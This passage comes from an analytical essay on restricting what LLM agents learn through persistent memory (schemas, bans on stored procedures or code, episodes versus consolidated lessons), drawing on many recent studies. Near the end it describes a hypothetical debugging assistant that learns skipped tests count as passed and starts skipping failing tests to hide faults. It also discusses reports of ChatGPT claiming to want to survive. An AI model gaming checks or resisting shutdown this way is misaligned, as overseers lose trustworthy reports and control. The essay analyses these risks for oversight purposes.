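The designer must also limit the number of records, because closed fields alone can't guarantee a limit on what the store holds. A thousand of the short records, kept in order, can hold about 17,500 bits, or 2.2 KB, which is more than the small program for Game of 24 described earlier. If the store doesn't preserve their order, the capacity falls to about 9,000 bits. With no limit on the number of records, a store that bans duplicates can still hold 186,880 bits, or 23 KB, because each of the 186,880 possible records may be present or absent. To use this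 space for a program, an agent would have to encode it as fake records and later decode them, which is unlikely to happen through ordinary learning.

One solution is to keep only the latest record for each component. The records for all 64 components then take up about 740 bits, less than 100 bytes, however long the agent works. The counting argument for size caps applies to this total, but here the designer has also chosen what the bits mean.

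This works only if new values actually replace old ones. xmemory keeps the earlier values of each record, with links to the sessions they came from. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat and Mansour, 2026) requires a correct memory to limit its active entries but keep archived ones recoverable. Archiving is a sensible way to keep old facts out of search results while preserving them for audits. But an agent that can search the archive can still learn from it, so a limit on learning has to count every version the agent can read.

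### What the agent can still learn

Suppose the debugging assistant may record the component that failed, the day, which of four listed repairs it tried, and whether the build then passed. After a few months it might find that an older library version fixed nine of eleven failures in the payments service, and that a longer timeout fixed none of six, so it would try the older version first next time. A strict schema therefore admits the facts the designer expected, along with counts and outcomes, which an agent can use to choose better among known options.

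A strict schema blocks lessons that nobody foresaw, which include most insights and nearly all procedures. Suppose repairs keep failing because two nightly jobs write to the same file. The agent could record each failed repair, but it would have nowhere to write down the cause if it found it. An insight can get in if the designer expected it, for example through a field for the usual cause of failure. Even a yes/no field can have a large effect if it turns on an instruction to work step by step.

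A blocklist lets in any unwanted information that its rules don't cover. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases in which people wanted an AI assistant to forget something, and sorted them into 15 categories. Their system, FENCE, keeps conversations in the user's chosen categories out of memory and leaves everything else eligible. The researchers found 14 of the categories in the first 30 cases. They found the last one, stigmatised or taboo activities, only when they coded the rest. A blocklist based on the first 30 cases would have had no rule for that category, while a whitelist would have excluded it by default, along with any useful information that nobody had thought to list.

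### What it costs to leave things out

Petrov and colleagues use a result from information theory to argue against memories that summarise text:

$$I(A;Z)\le I(A;X)$$

$X$ is the original text, $Z$ is the version in memory and $A$ is the answer to some future question. $I$ measures how much information one variable gives about another. Compression can't add information about the answer, and it may remove some. The inequality also applies to the ServiceConfig records. They keep everything needed to answer which database the session store uses, but lose almost everything needed to answer why the team gave up Postgres. A search over raw text would at least give the agent a chance of finding the reason.

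Someone therefore has to keep amending the schema. Petrov and colleagues recommend starting with a few high-value questions, then watching for repeated validation failures and requests for missing fields. Each change becomes a numbered migration, which updates the schema, prompts and validators and, where possible, fills in the new field for old records. A team whose services change every week has to do this work steadily, and until a migration adds the field it needs, the agent keeps losing the information that field would have held.

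Filling in old records also requires the original text. If the developers deleted it, the migration can only mark the missing values as unknown. If they kept it where the agent can search it, the agent has a second memory outside the schema. They could reasonably keep it where only the migration software has access, but they would then have another store to maintain.

Control over schema migrations matters even more when the schema is meant to restrict what an agent learns. Petrov and colleagues describe a path towards "self-evolving structured memory", in which observed use leads to proposed schema changes, though they don't want uncontrolled automation. An agent can usefully suggest a new field, but if it can also approve one, it can add the notes field that the designer left out.

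### Typed memory in products

Some products already sort entries by type, which can look like a whitelist. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a service, now in private beta, that divides memories into facts, events, instructions and tasks. It defines instructions as "Reusable procedures, workflows, and conventions". Tasks include active investigations and follow-ups, which lose priority after the session but don't automatically disappear. *Memory categories*, from the database company SurrealDB, similarly lists identity, knowledge, context, instructions and uncertainty, in addition to raw conversation turns.

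Typing entries restricts learning only if the designer leaves some types out. Cloudflare's types cover most of what an agent might keep, including procedures, and they help the service organise and retrieve it. The content of each entry is free text. The service also stores the original messages word for word and searches them when the agent queries it, so it may still retrieve information that the extraction step missed.

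The developer doesn't choose an entry's type either. According to InfoQ (2026), the service runs eight checks on extracted memories, and then a language model classifies them. The labels don't always match the definitions. Cloudflare counts preferences as facts, but its documentation, *Agent Memory*, includes an example in which the entry "The user prefers concise answers" has the type "instruction".

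A developer could try to use the labels as a restriction by deleting every entry of type "instruction", which also removes the source messages linked to each one. That would delete the harmless preference for concise answers but leave any procedure that the classifier had labelled as a fact.

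## What does an agent lose if it may not store procedures or code?

A ban on storing procedures still lets an agent store facts, episodes and insights in its own words, whereas a strict schema excludes nearly all of these along with most procedures. How much the agent loses under the ban depends on how much of its improvement comes from procedures, and on whether the ban covers only code or also steps written in prose.

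The narrow ban would exclude the debugging assistant's script for comparing version files but allow its three-step repair note. The broad ban would exclude both.

### How much the narrow ban reaches

Most skills are text with some commands mixed in. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), a benchmark that measures how much skills help agents, examined about 767,000 public skills and found that 60% were a single text file. Python files made up only 7% of files in the sample. A ban that deleted only program files would therefore leave most of these skills whole. A ban that also deleted every command inside the text would damage many more, and somebody would have to decide whether a sentence such as "run the installer with the verbose option" is code.

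Prose can also hold an algorithm. For Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle mentioned earlier, an agent could store the sentence "Try every order of the four numbers, every choice of operations and every grouping until the result is 24." The sentence is just over 100 characters long, and any model that can program can turn it back into code. The agent keeps the method but loses a program it has already tested and has to write it again.

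### The stored program that solved Game of 24

The best-known result for stored code comes from *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, April 2025), which gave models a text memory that carried over from one problem to the next. The same model decided what to keep, rewrite or delete, and it had to judge which solutions were worth saving without an answer key.

In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, using each once. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is $8 \times (7 + 7 - 11)$. GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, solved 10% of 100 puzzles with an ordinary prompt and 99% with memory. Early on, the model with memory wrote a Python program that tried every combination, then saved the program and reused it on later puzzles.

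Part of that gain could have come from the prompt, which included instructions to write and run code when useful, so Suzgun and colleagues also tested the same prompt with an empty memory.

| Task | Model | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt, empty memory | Best result with curated memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10% | 19% | 99% |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 10% | 14% |
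| Filling in missing operators | GPT-4o | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| Filling in missing operators | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 56% | 100% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPT-4o | 20% | 37% | 40% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 37% | 50% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPT-4o | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 60% | 69% |

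On Game of 24, memory accounts for 80 points of GPT-4o's 89-point gain. Claude had the same kind of memory but kept doing the arithmetic without code, so it never had a good program to store. On a task that involved filling in an equation's missing operators, most of GPT-4o's gain came from the prompt.

On AIME, Claude's score rose from 23% to 50%, but the detailed prompt alone raised it to 37%. The remaining 13 points amount to four questions out of 30. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the improvement to stored algebraic and combinatorial insights, which a narrow ban would still allow.

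GPT-4o wrote the stored program itself, so it already had the ability to solve the puzzles, but it rarely solved them with an empty memory. The stored copy led it to use the right method every time, so the memory was clearly eliciting an existing ability. A one-line reminder to solve these puzzles by exhaustive search in Python might have worked nearly as well, though the experiment didn't test one. Current coding agents routinely write and run short programs, so they could probably rewrite the solver for each puzzle and lose only a little time. The experiment's headline figure is therefore weaker evidence about these agents than it appears. Two early reasoning models in the experiment, o1 and DeepSeek R1, gained little, but the researchers attribute this to solutions that were too long-winded to store well, so the result isn't good evidence that stronger models have no use for stored code.

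Longer programs are harder to replace. On the ten SkillsBench tasks where skills helped most, they raised scores by an average of 67 points, and Li and colleagues found that the skills for these tasks often contained scripts with carefully chosen default settings. On one of these tasks, detecting intrusions, agents' success rate rose from 0% to 81.5%. An agent under a narrow ban could keep the settings as facts and rewrite the script around them, but it would have to get the rest of the script right each time. It might also keep the script in a shared code repository, which a rule about memory may not cover.

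Voyager is a Minecraft agent that saves its routines as JavaScript in a skill library. In the original 2023 paper, a version without the library tended to stop making progress in the later stages, which fits the idea that stored code matters most when new routines build on old ones. The full agent reached early milestones up to 15.3 times faster than earlier agents, but this figure doesn't isolate the library's effect, because those agents also lacked Voyager's methods for choosing its next goal and for correcting its code after errors.

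### What happens when agents reuse prose procedures

The best evidence on the broad ban comes from Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. They gave agents the same past experience in different forms and compared the results. They tested two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks came from SkillsBench and two versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs that automatic tests mark as passed or failed.

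For each task, the researchers collected several runs and picked five as source material. They then compared three conditions:

- With no memory, the agent received only the task.
- With workflow memory, it also received a cleaned-up record of the five runs, which is closer to an episode than to a procedure.
- With a skill, it received a short text file that a model had distilled from the same runs. The file listed when to use the procedure, the steps, common failures and how to check the result.

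They repeated this with six mixes of source runs, from five successes to five failures. The table gives success rates for the two extremes.

| Agent and tasks | No memory | Workflow memory, five successes | Skill, five successes | Skill, five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59% | 45% | 75% | 52% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 54% | 73% | 75% | 43% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 51% | 53% | 73% | 45% |
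| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50% | 62% | 79% | 48% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56% | 53% | 67% | 46% |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 48% | 55% | 74% | 41% |

Skills from five successes raised the success rate in all six rows, by an average of 21 points, while skills from five failures lowered it in all six, by an average of seven. Workflow memory had inconsistent effects even with good sources. On Terminal-Bench 2, it lowered Codex's success rate from 59% to 45% but raised Gemini's from 50% to 62%.

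A working agent won't always have five successes to learn from. In a paired comparison across all six mixes, skills beat no memory by only 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.3 to +8.0. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the comparison seems to reuse a single no-memory run per task for all six mixes. Skills had a clearer advantage over workflow memory, at 6.1 points.

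It also matters whether the agent knows which runs worked. On Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini succeeded 75% of the time with skills written from three successful runs and two failed ones. When the model writing the skills couldn't see which runs had succeeded, Gemini's success rate was only 40%, worse than with no memory. A broad ban would keep an agent from storing bad procedures like these as well as good ones.

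#### Why the skills helped

To find out what the skills changed, Jiang and colleagues had a language model compare 528 sets of three runs, one from each condition. In 65.7% of cases, the model attributed the skill's effect to procedural anchoring, meaning that the skill gave the agent a usable order of steps, a checklist or a plan for checking its work. In only 4.5% of cases, it attributed the effect mainly to the skill supplying knowledge that the agent lacked.

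One task was to speed up the checkout page of a web shop. The page needs the user, the shop's settings and the user's profile, and it can't request the profile until the user has loaded. Without memory, the agent failed a test because its page answered in 7 milliseconds, which suggested that it was bypassing the outside service. With workflow memory, the agent loaded the user and settings together and only then requested the profile. That took 915 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. The skill's advice was to request dependent data as soon as the data it depends on has arrived, without waiting for anything else. The agent followed it, cut the time to about 710 milliseconds and passed every test. The advice was a few lines of prose, so the narrow ban would allow it.

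The study doesn't measure how much facts would have helped, because its skills had little chance to supply them. The skill-writing prompt instructed the model to describe a repeatable process and leave out file paths and task-specific data. The 4.5% figure therefore doesn't show that an agent limited to facts would keep hardly any of the benefit.

There is some evidence that facts matter. Li and colleagues list several recurring features of the most helpful SkillsBench skills, including the best data sources, quirks in how to read them, and the exact file format the tests expect. An agent could store all of these as facts under a ban on either procedures or code.

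Skills mostly prevented practical errors. Failures to set up the working environment fell from 5.3% of runs without memory to 0.2% with skills, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the algorithm fell only slightly, from 8.3% to 7.4%. But in 10% of runs, the agent misapplied or ignored its skill.

### Old tasks and new ones

Jiang and colleagues tested each skill on the task it came from. After an agent had solved a task five times, it received a procedure distilled from those solutions and tried the task again. The skill writer had instructions to generalise, but the checkout advice fits its task very closely. The gains of up to 29 points are therefore good evidence about jobs that recur almost unchanged, such as a nightly build, but they don't show what the agent would lose on new tasks.

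The researchers also kept only tasks on which the agent had both succeeded and failed without memory. The agent could already do these tasks some of the time, and the skills made it more consistent. When assessing a ban, this looks more like eliciting an existing capability than adding a new one.

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the better source on new tasks. It covers the process behind many recent systems, including Memp, which builds, retrieves and updates procedures in a cycle. The researchers took five kinds of work and split the tasks in each into two halves. One model attempted the first half, and then the same model or another condensed the successes and failures into a single skill. The first model then attempted the unseen half with and without the skill. Six models did the tasks and five wrote skills, which gives 30 pairings for each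 kind of work.

| Kind of work | Average change in score, in points | Pairings that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | +3.6 | 13% |
| Calling software tools over several turns | +2.9 | 17% |
| Answering questions by searching the web | +2.3 | 33% |
| Repairing software | +2.1 | 13% |
| Simulated household tasks | +0.5 | 47% |

The average gain over all five is about 2.3 points, roughly a tenth of the gain from successful runs on repeated tasks. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and a skill for all spreadsheet work is bound to be less specific than a skill for one spreadsheet job. Still, it suggests that an agent loses far less from a broad ban when each task is new.

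The gains varied widely. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 gained 9.7 points on average across the five skill writers, and nearly 15 with skills from the best writer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that was itself poor at spreadsheets. When GPT-5.4 wrote its own skills, it gained about four points on average across the five kinds of work. Of these figures, the last is closest to what an agent that learns on its own would lose under a ban.

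### Sparing the procedures that people write

A ban could apply only to procedures that the agent writes, and still allow skills that people write or choose. Those skills don't come from the agent's experience, so allowing them wouldn't let the agent learn by itself, and they seem to help more than the procedures it writes.

Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, science and office work. Skills that contributors had written or taken from public collections raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. For three combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills.

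| Agent and model | Gain with curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

In an earlier round of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered scores by 1.3 points, a figure that *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, repeats. The tasks have changed since, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against directly comparing scores from different versions.

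In this test, the agent received a task and was told to write a skill for it without solving it, so the self-written skills were not lessons from experience. A fresh session then tried to solve the task with that skill, and sometimes never found the file. The results show that models are poor at writing procedures for work they haven't attempted, which is not a strong case for allowing only human-written procedures. The skills in the Jiang and Huang studies came from actual runs, and many of them helped.

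A fairer comparison comes from SkillLearnBench, a benchmark for methods that generate skills. According to *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which describes an agent that creates and manages its own skills, agents on this benchmark did better with self-created skills than with none, but better still with human-written ones. This suggests that an agent restricted to human-written procedures could often do better than one restricted to its own, if someone has written a suitable procedure.

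The main drawback is that people have to write the skills instead. Huang and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of labour and can't keep pace with what agents now do. No public collection will contain the repair sequence for one company's payments service, so an employee would have to write it, perhaps after reading the agent's logs. The benchmark also overstates the benefit of human-written skills, because Li and colleagues chose theirs from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. A company with skills of ordinary quality should expect a gain of less than 16.6 points.

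A skill need not take much work to write. Short and standard-length skills raised success by 19 to 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. The median instruction file in the public collections is 4.8 KB, so five files of that size would fit under a 25 KB cap.

### The cost by type of work

The broad ban hurts an agent most on repeated jobs with many steps. Setting up an environment, starting services in the right order and producing a file in an exact format all involve details that an agent can get wrong each time unless it has a stored procedure to follow. When the same job keeps coming back and the agent has a record of successful runs, results from Jiang and colleagues suggest a loss of 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss would be much smaller under the narrow ban because the skills behind these results were text files, though how much smaller depends on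 whether the commands in them count as code.

An agent can also do much worse at specialised work, especially if the ban covers procedures written by people. In SkillsBench, curated skills added 28.8 points in natural science and 24.1 in media production, but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think skills help most with procedures that were rare in the models' training data. For mathematics and common programming tasks, the model's weights already contain much of what a skill would provide. A laboratory with unusual instruments would therefore lose more than a software company.

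An agent without stored procedures can be expected to lose a few points on new tasks of a familiar kind, and in some cases it would do better without them. Huang and colleagues found that skills made performance worse in a quarter of all pairings. Even the curated skills in SkillsBench lowered success on 13 of 87 tasks, usually because they prescribed a heavy method where a simple one would have worked.

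An agent loses least on one-off questions. On GPQA Diamond, memory raised GPT-4o's score by one point at most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about nine points, but Suzgun and colleagues describe the useful entries as snippets of relevant knowledge, which an agent may store even under the broad ban. The loss is intermediate for questions that require web searches. Each question may come up only once, but the agent goes through similar steps to answer all of them, so a stored search routine can still help.

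## Can facts and past episodes replace a banned procedure?

These estimates assume that an agent with no stored procedure must act without knowing it. But if the agent can work out the procedure from the facts and episodes it is still allowed to keep, the ban changes how it writes its notes and does little to limit what it learns.

### Knowing that and knowing how

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is so. A bad player could learn every truth about a game and still play badly. He also argued that a person must know how to use a fact intelligently. If this always required knowing another fact, using that fact would require yet another, and so on without end.

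The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the opposing view, intellectualism. In its simplest form, intellectualism holds that knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that someone can watch a swimmer, learn that this is a way to swim, and still be unable to swim. Many intellectualists reply that the learner must grasp the method in a practical form. One of them, Pavese, compares this form to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the system can already carry out.

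Current coding agents often meet that condition. They can already run tests, label a version and install software, so they mostly need to know which of these to do and in what order. A statement of fact can contain this information, as in "The team's way of releasing the payments service is to update the database, then run the tests, then tag the version." A ban that identified procedures by their grammar would allow this sentence because it is phrased as a description.

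Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposes that people first store instructions as facts, which they interpret using general problem-solving habits. Practice then compiles the facts into rules that produce behaviour directly. For example, someone who phones Mary at first recalls her number and dials it digit by digit. With practice, composition merges the dialling steps into one, and proceduralization builds the number into the rule, which becomes "if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 432-2815". The compiled rule is faster and uses less working memory than interpreting facts, but it is less flexible because it works only for Mary.

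An agent with frozen weights and a text memory never compiles what it stores into a rule. It has to read and interpret a stored checklist every time, just as it does with a fact. By Anderson's standard, only code that runs directly, or a change to the weights, resembles a compiled rule. The narrow ban on code therefore follows his boundary fairly closely, whereas the broad ban separates two kinds of text that the model uses in much the same way. An agent may also fail to follow a written procedure properly. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes agents that retrieve the right workflow and then skip some of its steps.

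Episodes can also produce procedures. In *ACT*, which presents a later version of the theory called ACT-R, Anderson (1996) says that people learn to solve problems mainly by imitating solved examples. A student sees $3x + 7 = 13$ become $3x = 6$, recalls that $7 + 6 = 13$, and from this one episode and one fact forms a rule for equations of this kind.

### A release checklist in three forms

Suppose the debugging assistant also releases new versions of the payments service. It could store what it knows in any of these forms:

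| Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Procedure | "1. Update the database. 2. Run the tests. 3. Tag the version. 4. Install it on one server and wait ten minutes. 5. Install it on the rest." |
| Episode | "3 March: updated the database, ran the tests (all passed), tagged version 2.4, restarted the cache, installed on one server, saw no errors for ten minutes, installed on the rest. Release succeeded." |
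| Facts | "The tests need the updated database." "Customers can download a version once it has a tag." "The installer uses the latest tag." "Faulty releases usually show errors on the first server within ten minutes." |

Five steps can go in 120 different orders. A model with knowledge of software can use the four facts to narrow these down to one. The database update has to come before the tests, the tests should come before the tag because customers can see it, the installer needs the tag, and it makes sense to try one server first. Without the fact about customers, three orders remain even if the agent always tests before installing, and two of them would offer customers an untested version.

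The episode takes less reasoning to use because the agent can repeat it. But the agent can't tell whether every release includes restarting the cache or whether this one did because the cache had frozen that day. A record of a second release without the restart would suggest the step is optional.

Developers already use models to turn records of past episodes into procedures. In *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025), a frozen model reads a full record of observations, actions and rewards and divides it into smaller tasks. For each task, it writes a goal, the conditions in which the procedure applies, the actions in general terms, and what should be true afterwards. A ban on procedures would stop an agent from saving the result, but the agent could produce it again in its context window before each release, though this would take some time and tokens.

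Less capable models may not be able to work out a missing procedure. *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that had to complete transactions with people named in a note about a trip. It failed to work out that it first had to match the names to contacts, so it called a function that didn't exist and reread the same documentation until it ran out of steps. It completed the task when it had a workflow written by a stronger model. In *Memp*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) also found that procedures built by a stronger model could substantially improve a weaker one. A ban on procedures may therefore restrict a small model but barely affect a large one, and it will probably restrict models less as they improve.

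### What happened when agents kept their episodes

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that keep episodes with agents that rewrite them into lessons. In its main test, ARC-AGI Stream, each puzzle shows pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the agent has to write a Python function that turns each input into its output. The researchers built the puzzles from six rules for selecting objects, such as choosing the largest, and seven changes to make to them, such as recolouring, so they could see when an agent's lessons mixed up different types of puzzle.

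The agent keeps episodes, each a puzzle and its solution, in one store and lessons in another. It can retain an episode, delete an entry, or consolidate several episodes into a lesson. In the free condition, it chooses among these three actions at each step. In the forced condition, it must consolidate at every step and can't carry any episodes forward. In the episode-only condition, it can only retain and delete.

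Agents in the free condition soon filled the episode store and wrote few lessons. According to the abstract, they were twice as accurate as agents in the forced condition, and episode-only agents did as well as free ones. The doubling doesn't appear in the table of ten repeated runs with GPT-5.4. When the agent updated its memory after every puzzle, free choice led by 49.0% to 43.2% at the end. Forced consolidation led by 47.8% to 39.8% when the agent updated after every 8 puzzles, and by 59.0% to 55.4% when it updated after every 32.

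The advantage of simply keeping the episodes is much clearer. These results are also for GPT-5.4, tested on 50 new puzzles of the same types:

| What the agent could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Lessons, rewritten after every puzzle | 43.2% |
| Lessons, new ones added but old ones never changed | 50.0% |
| Lessons, added or deleted but never edited | 64.0% |
| Lessons, each written without sight of earlier ones | 70.0% |
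| Episodes with solutions in plain language | 70.4% |
| Episodes with solutions in code | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues report the variation between runs for the first two rows and the last two, but not for the middle three. Still, the pattern suggests that editing old lessons causes much of the damage.

The last two rows also suggest that a narrow ban requiring an agent to describe its solutions in words instead of code would lower its score by about six points. The gap was larger in the share of puzzles solved during the stream, which was 86% with code and 66% with plain language.

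But these episodes contained correct solutions, and another puzzle of the same type needs a similar solution. A broad ban on procedures would let in nearly everything it was meant to exclude if it counted these records as episodes.

The other tests used records of agents working in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that agents operate by writing code, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In these tests, each episode summarized one run. The researchers placed all the episodes in the context window and compared this approach with three methods that turn runs into lessons: Dynamic Cheatsheet; ACE, which maintains a growing playbook; and Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable workflows.

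| Test and model | No memory | All episodes | Best consolidating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-Mini | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-Mini | 52 | 59 | 57 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4-Mini | 18 | 47 | 23 |
| WebShop, GPT-5-Mini | 39 | 53 | 59 |
| WebShop, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 59 | 32 |

The AppWorld figures are percentages of tasks completed, and the WebShop figures are average rewards out of 100. Episodes were competitive with the best consolidating method, beating it in four of the seven rows, but they slightly lowered Haiku's score on AppWorld. The WebShop comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers left ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet out of most of the test after both scored close to zero in a first trial.

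### How repeated rewriting spoils a memory

The researchers took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions one at a time, and had it update its lessons after each. The abstract states that the model then failed on 54% of the puzzles, but according to the body of the paper, its accuracy fell to about 54%, so it failed on about 46%.

Part of the fall from 100% may come from choosing puzzles the model had happened to solve. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, repeated over ten runs, its average score still fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of consolidation, even though the memory was built from correct answers.

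Zhang and colleagues found three causes. The agent grouped episodes that didn't belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and, when it kept seeing similar puzzles, wrote lessons that fitted only those. On WebShop, Agent Workflow Memory raised the success rate from 20% without memory to 64% with eight examples, but with 128 examples the rate fell back to 20%. One stored workflow kept the agent clicking "Next" when it should have bought the product, and deleting that workflow improved the results.

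Newer models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. Over 400 steps on the grid puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%, well below what it scored without memory.

Banning procedures but allowing episodes may therefore block little learning, at least when new tasks resemble old ones. A ban on consolidation, which leaves the agent only its episodes, may reduce performance only slightly and could even improve it, though the agent would lose the early gains that several models made from their first lessons. A milder rule that let the agent add and delete lessons but not edit them would keep some of those gains and avoid much of the damage.

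Keeping every episode also takes a lot of space. Adding unrelated puzzles until the prompt reached about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points, so long contexts alone don't explain the failures. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that raw records grow without limit and that agents will eventually have to condense them. Under a tight size cap, an agent that could neither store procedures nor consolidate its records would have to discard most of its experience.

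### Why distilled skills did better elsewhere

Jiang and colleagues found that skills beat cleaned-up records of past runs by about six points, which seems to contradict the results above. But a model wrote those skills only once, and the agents used them on the tasks the skills came from. Zhang and colleagues had agents update their lessons up to hundreds of times and mostly tested them on new tasks of the same types. The best episodes in Zhang's study also contained correct solutions, while many of the records in Jiang's came from failed runs.

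Both results could easily be true. A short procedure written once from a few good runs can be easier to follow than the runs themselves, but it can get worse if the agent keeps merging it with others. In the Zhang study, too, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% over ten runs on the 19 puzzles when it consolidated all the solutions in one pass, against 55.8% when it updated its lessons after each puzzle. For jobs that repeat unchanged, then, banning procedures but not episodes might lower performance by around six points.

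Banning procedures could do more harm when an agent moves to an unfamiliar environment. *LifeMem* (2026), citing earlier work, says that systems that retrieve similar past runs fail to transfer experience to different environments. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, describes procedures as more compact and easier to reuse across tasks, but cautions that they leave out the evidence that justified them. An agent might save a shortcut that worked on one test as though it were a general method.

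### Can a fact change an agent's aims?

A procedure ban also doesn't restrict what an agent comes to believe. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that new beliefs can change what an agent in effect pursues. Most beliefs only help it pursue the same goals more effectively, but some change what those goals apply to. Suppose an agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that some animals or AI systems are people, and stores that conclusion. It will then apply its values quite differently. The stored sentence contains no steps, so even the broad ban would allow it.

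The debugging assistant could run into a more ordinary version. It has a standing aim to keep the nightly build passing, and it correctly learns that the build report counts skipped tests as passed. It can now achieve its aim by skipping every test that fails. The aim arguably hasn't changed, since the assistant always had to satisfy the report, but the team would find that it had started hiding faults it used to repair. The same fact could also lead the assistant to warn the team about the report, so the outcome depends on the model's training as well as its memory.

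Herd's evidence that this already happens is thin. He mentions conversations in which ChatGPT, possibly helped by its memory feature, claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but he hasn't studied these reports closely or reproduced them. He suggests giving an agent a simple memory in a text-based virtual world and observing how its beliefs and values develop. This experiment wouldn't require a very capable agent.

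In the comments, a reader named plex went further, calling this one of the main reasons most current alignment work will fail with future systems. Herd disagreed because these agents still have a language model at their core, so aligning it remains useful, though it probably leaves a gap. Another reader, StanislavKrym, suggested that an obedient AI might decide its widespread use was bad for humanity and stop cooperating. Herd considered this one of many possible outcomes and very hard to predict, and neither exchange produced any data.

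Anderson gives a reason to think that facts are less dangerous than procedures. A gullible child who hears "If you want something, then you can assume it has happened" can find out that it's false and ignore it, but if the child learned it as an automatic rule, they would never try to achieve anything. Agents also seem to benefit from doubting what they have stored. When Zhang and colleagues optimised the prompt for an agent with a badly degraded memory, the best version included an instruction to treat stored strategies as tentative hints, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. Such doubt protects an agent from false beliefs, but it doesn't help with the fact about skipped tests, because that fact is true.

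Herd would like agents not to learn beliefs that change their aims, but he thinks it would be hard to separate those beliefs from useful ones. If a developer deleted the entry about skipped tests, the assistant would accept the build report as accurate.

### What a stricter ban would have to exclude

To stop the assistant from reconstructing its release checklist, a ban would have to cover sequences of actions wherever they appear, including in episodes. The record of 3 March would then shrink to something like "Version 2.4 is on all the servers."

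The restriction would also have to cover outcome labels, which tell the agent which runs are worth copying. Agent Workflow Memory, as *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes it, draws its workflows from successful runs, and the skills in the Jiang study could do harm when their writer lacked such labels. But deleting the words "Release succeeded" doesn't hide the outcome if the same entry mentions ten minutes without errors, or if a later one mentions customers using version 2.4.

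The four dependency facts in the table contain most of the checklist, so a ban that left them in memory would leave a capable model with most of the procedure. Without them, the assistant might well tag an untested version.

Comparing agents that have episodes with agents that have no memory gives a rough idea of how much performance would fall without episodes. On the grid puzzles, GPT-5.4 would drop from between 70% and 77% to about 39%. GPT-5.4-Mini would drop from 59% to 52% on AppWorld, and from 90% to 54% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The real loss might be smaller because the agent could still keep other facts, but the study doesn't show how much those would help. It included Mem0's software, which stores facts and preferences, but reported how far performance fell from its peak, not how much the software had added.

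Without its history, the assistant also couldn't see that it had already tried a longer timeout on Friday, undo a change it made last week, or resume a half-finished release. Developers could keep complete logs that only people can read, which would preserve the audit trail but wouldn't help the agent with these tasks. Even then, the code repository and server logs would record many of the same steps, and a coding agent would struggle to do its job without access to them.

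## What does requiring human-readable memory rule out?

A readability requirement would stop the debugging assistant from keeping a compiled program unless it also stored the source code. The assistant could keep its scripts, since a programmer can read them. It could also keep its release checklist, the record of 3 March and the four facts, because the requirement limits the form of an entry and not its kind.

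The requirement does exclude opaque memory, which can carry learning from one task to the next in several ways.

### How unreadable memory carries learning

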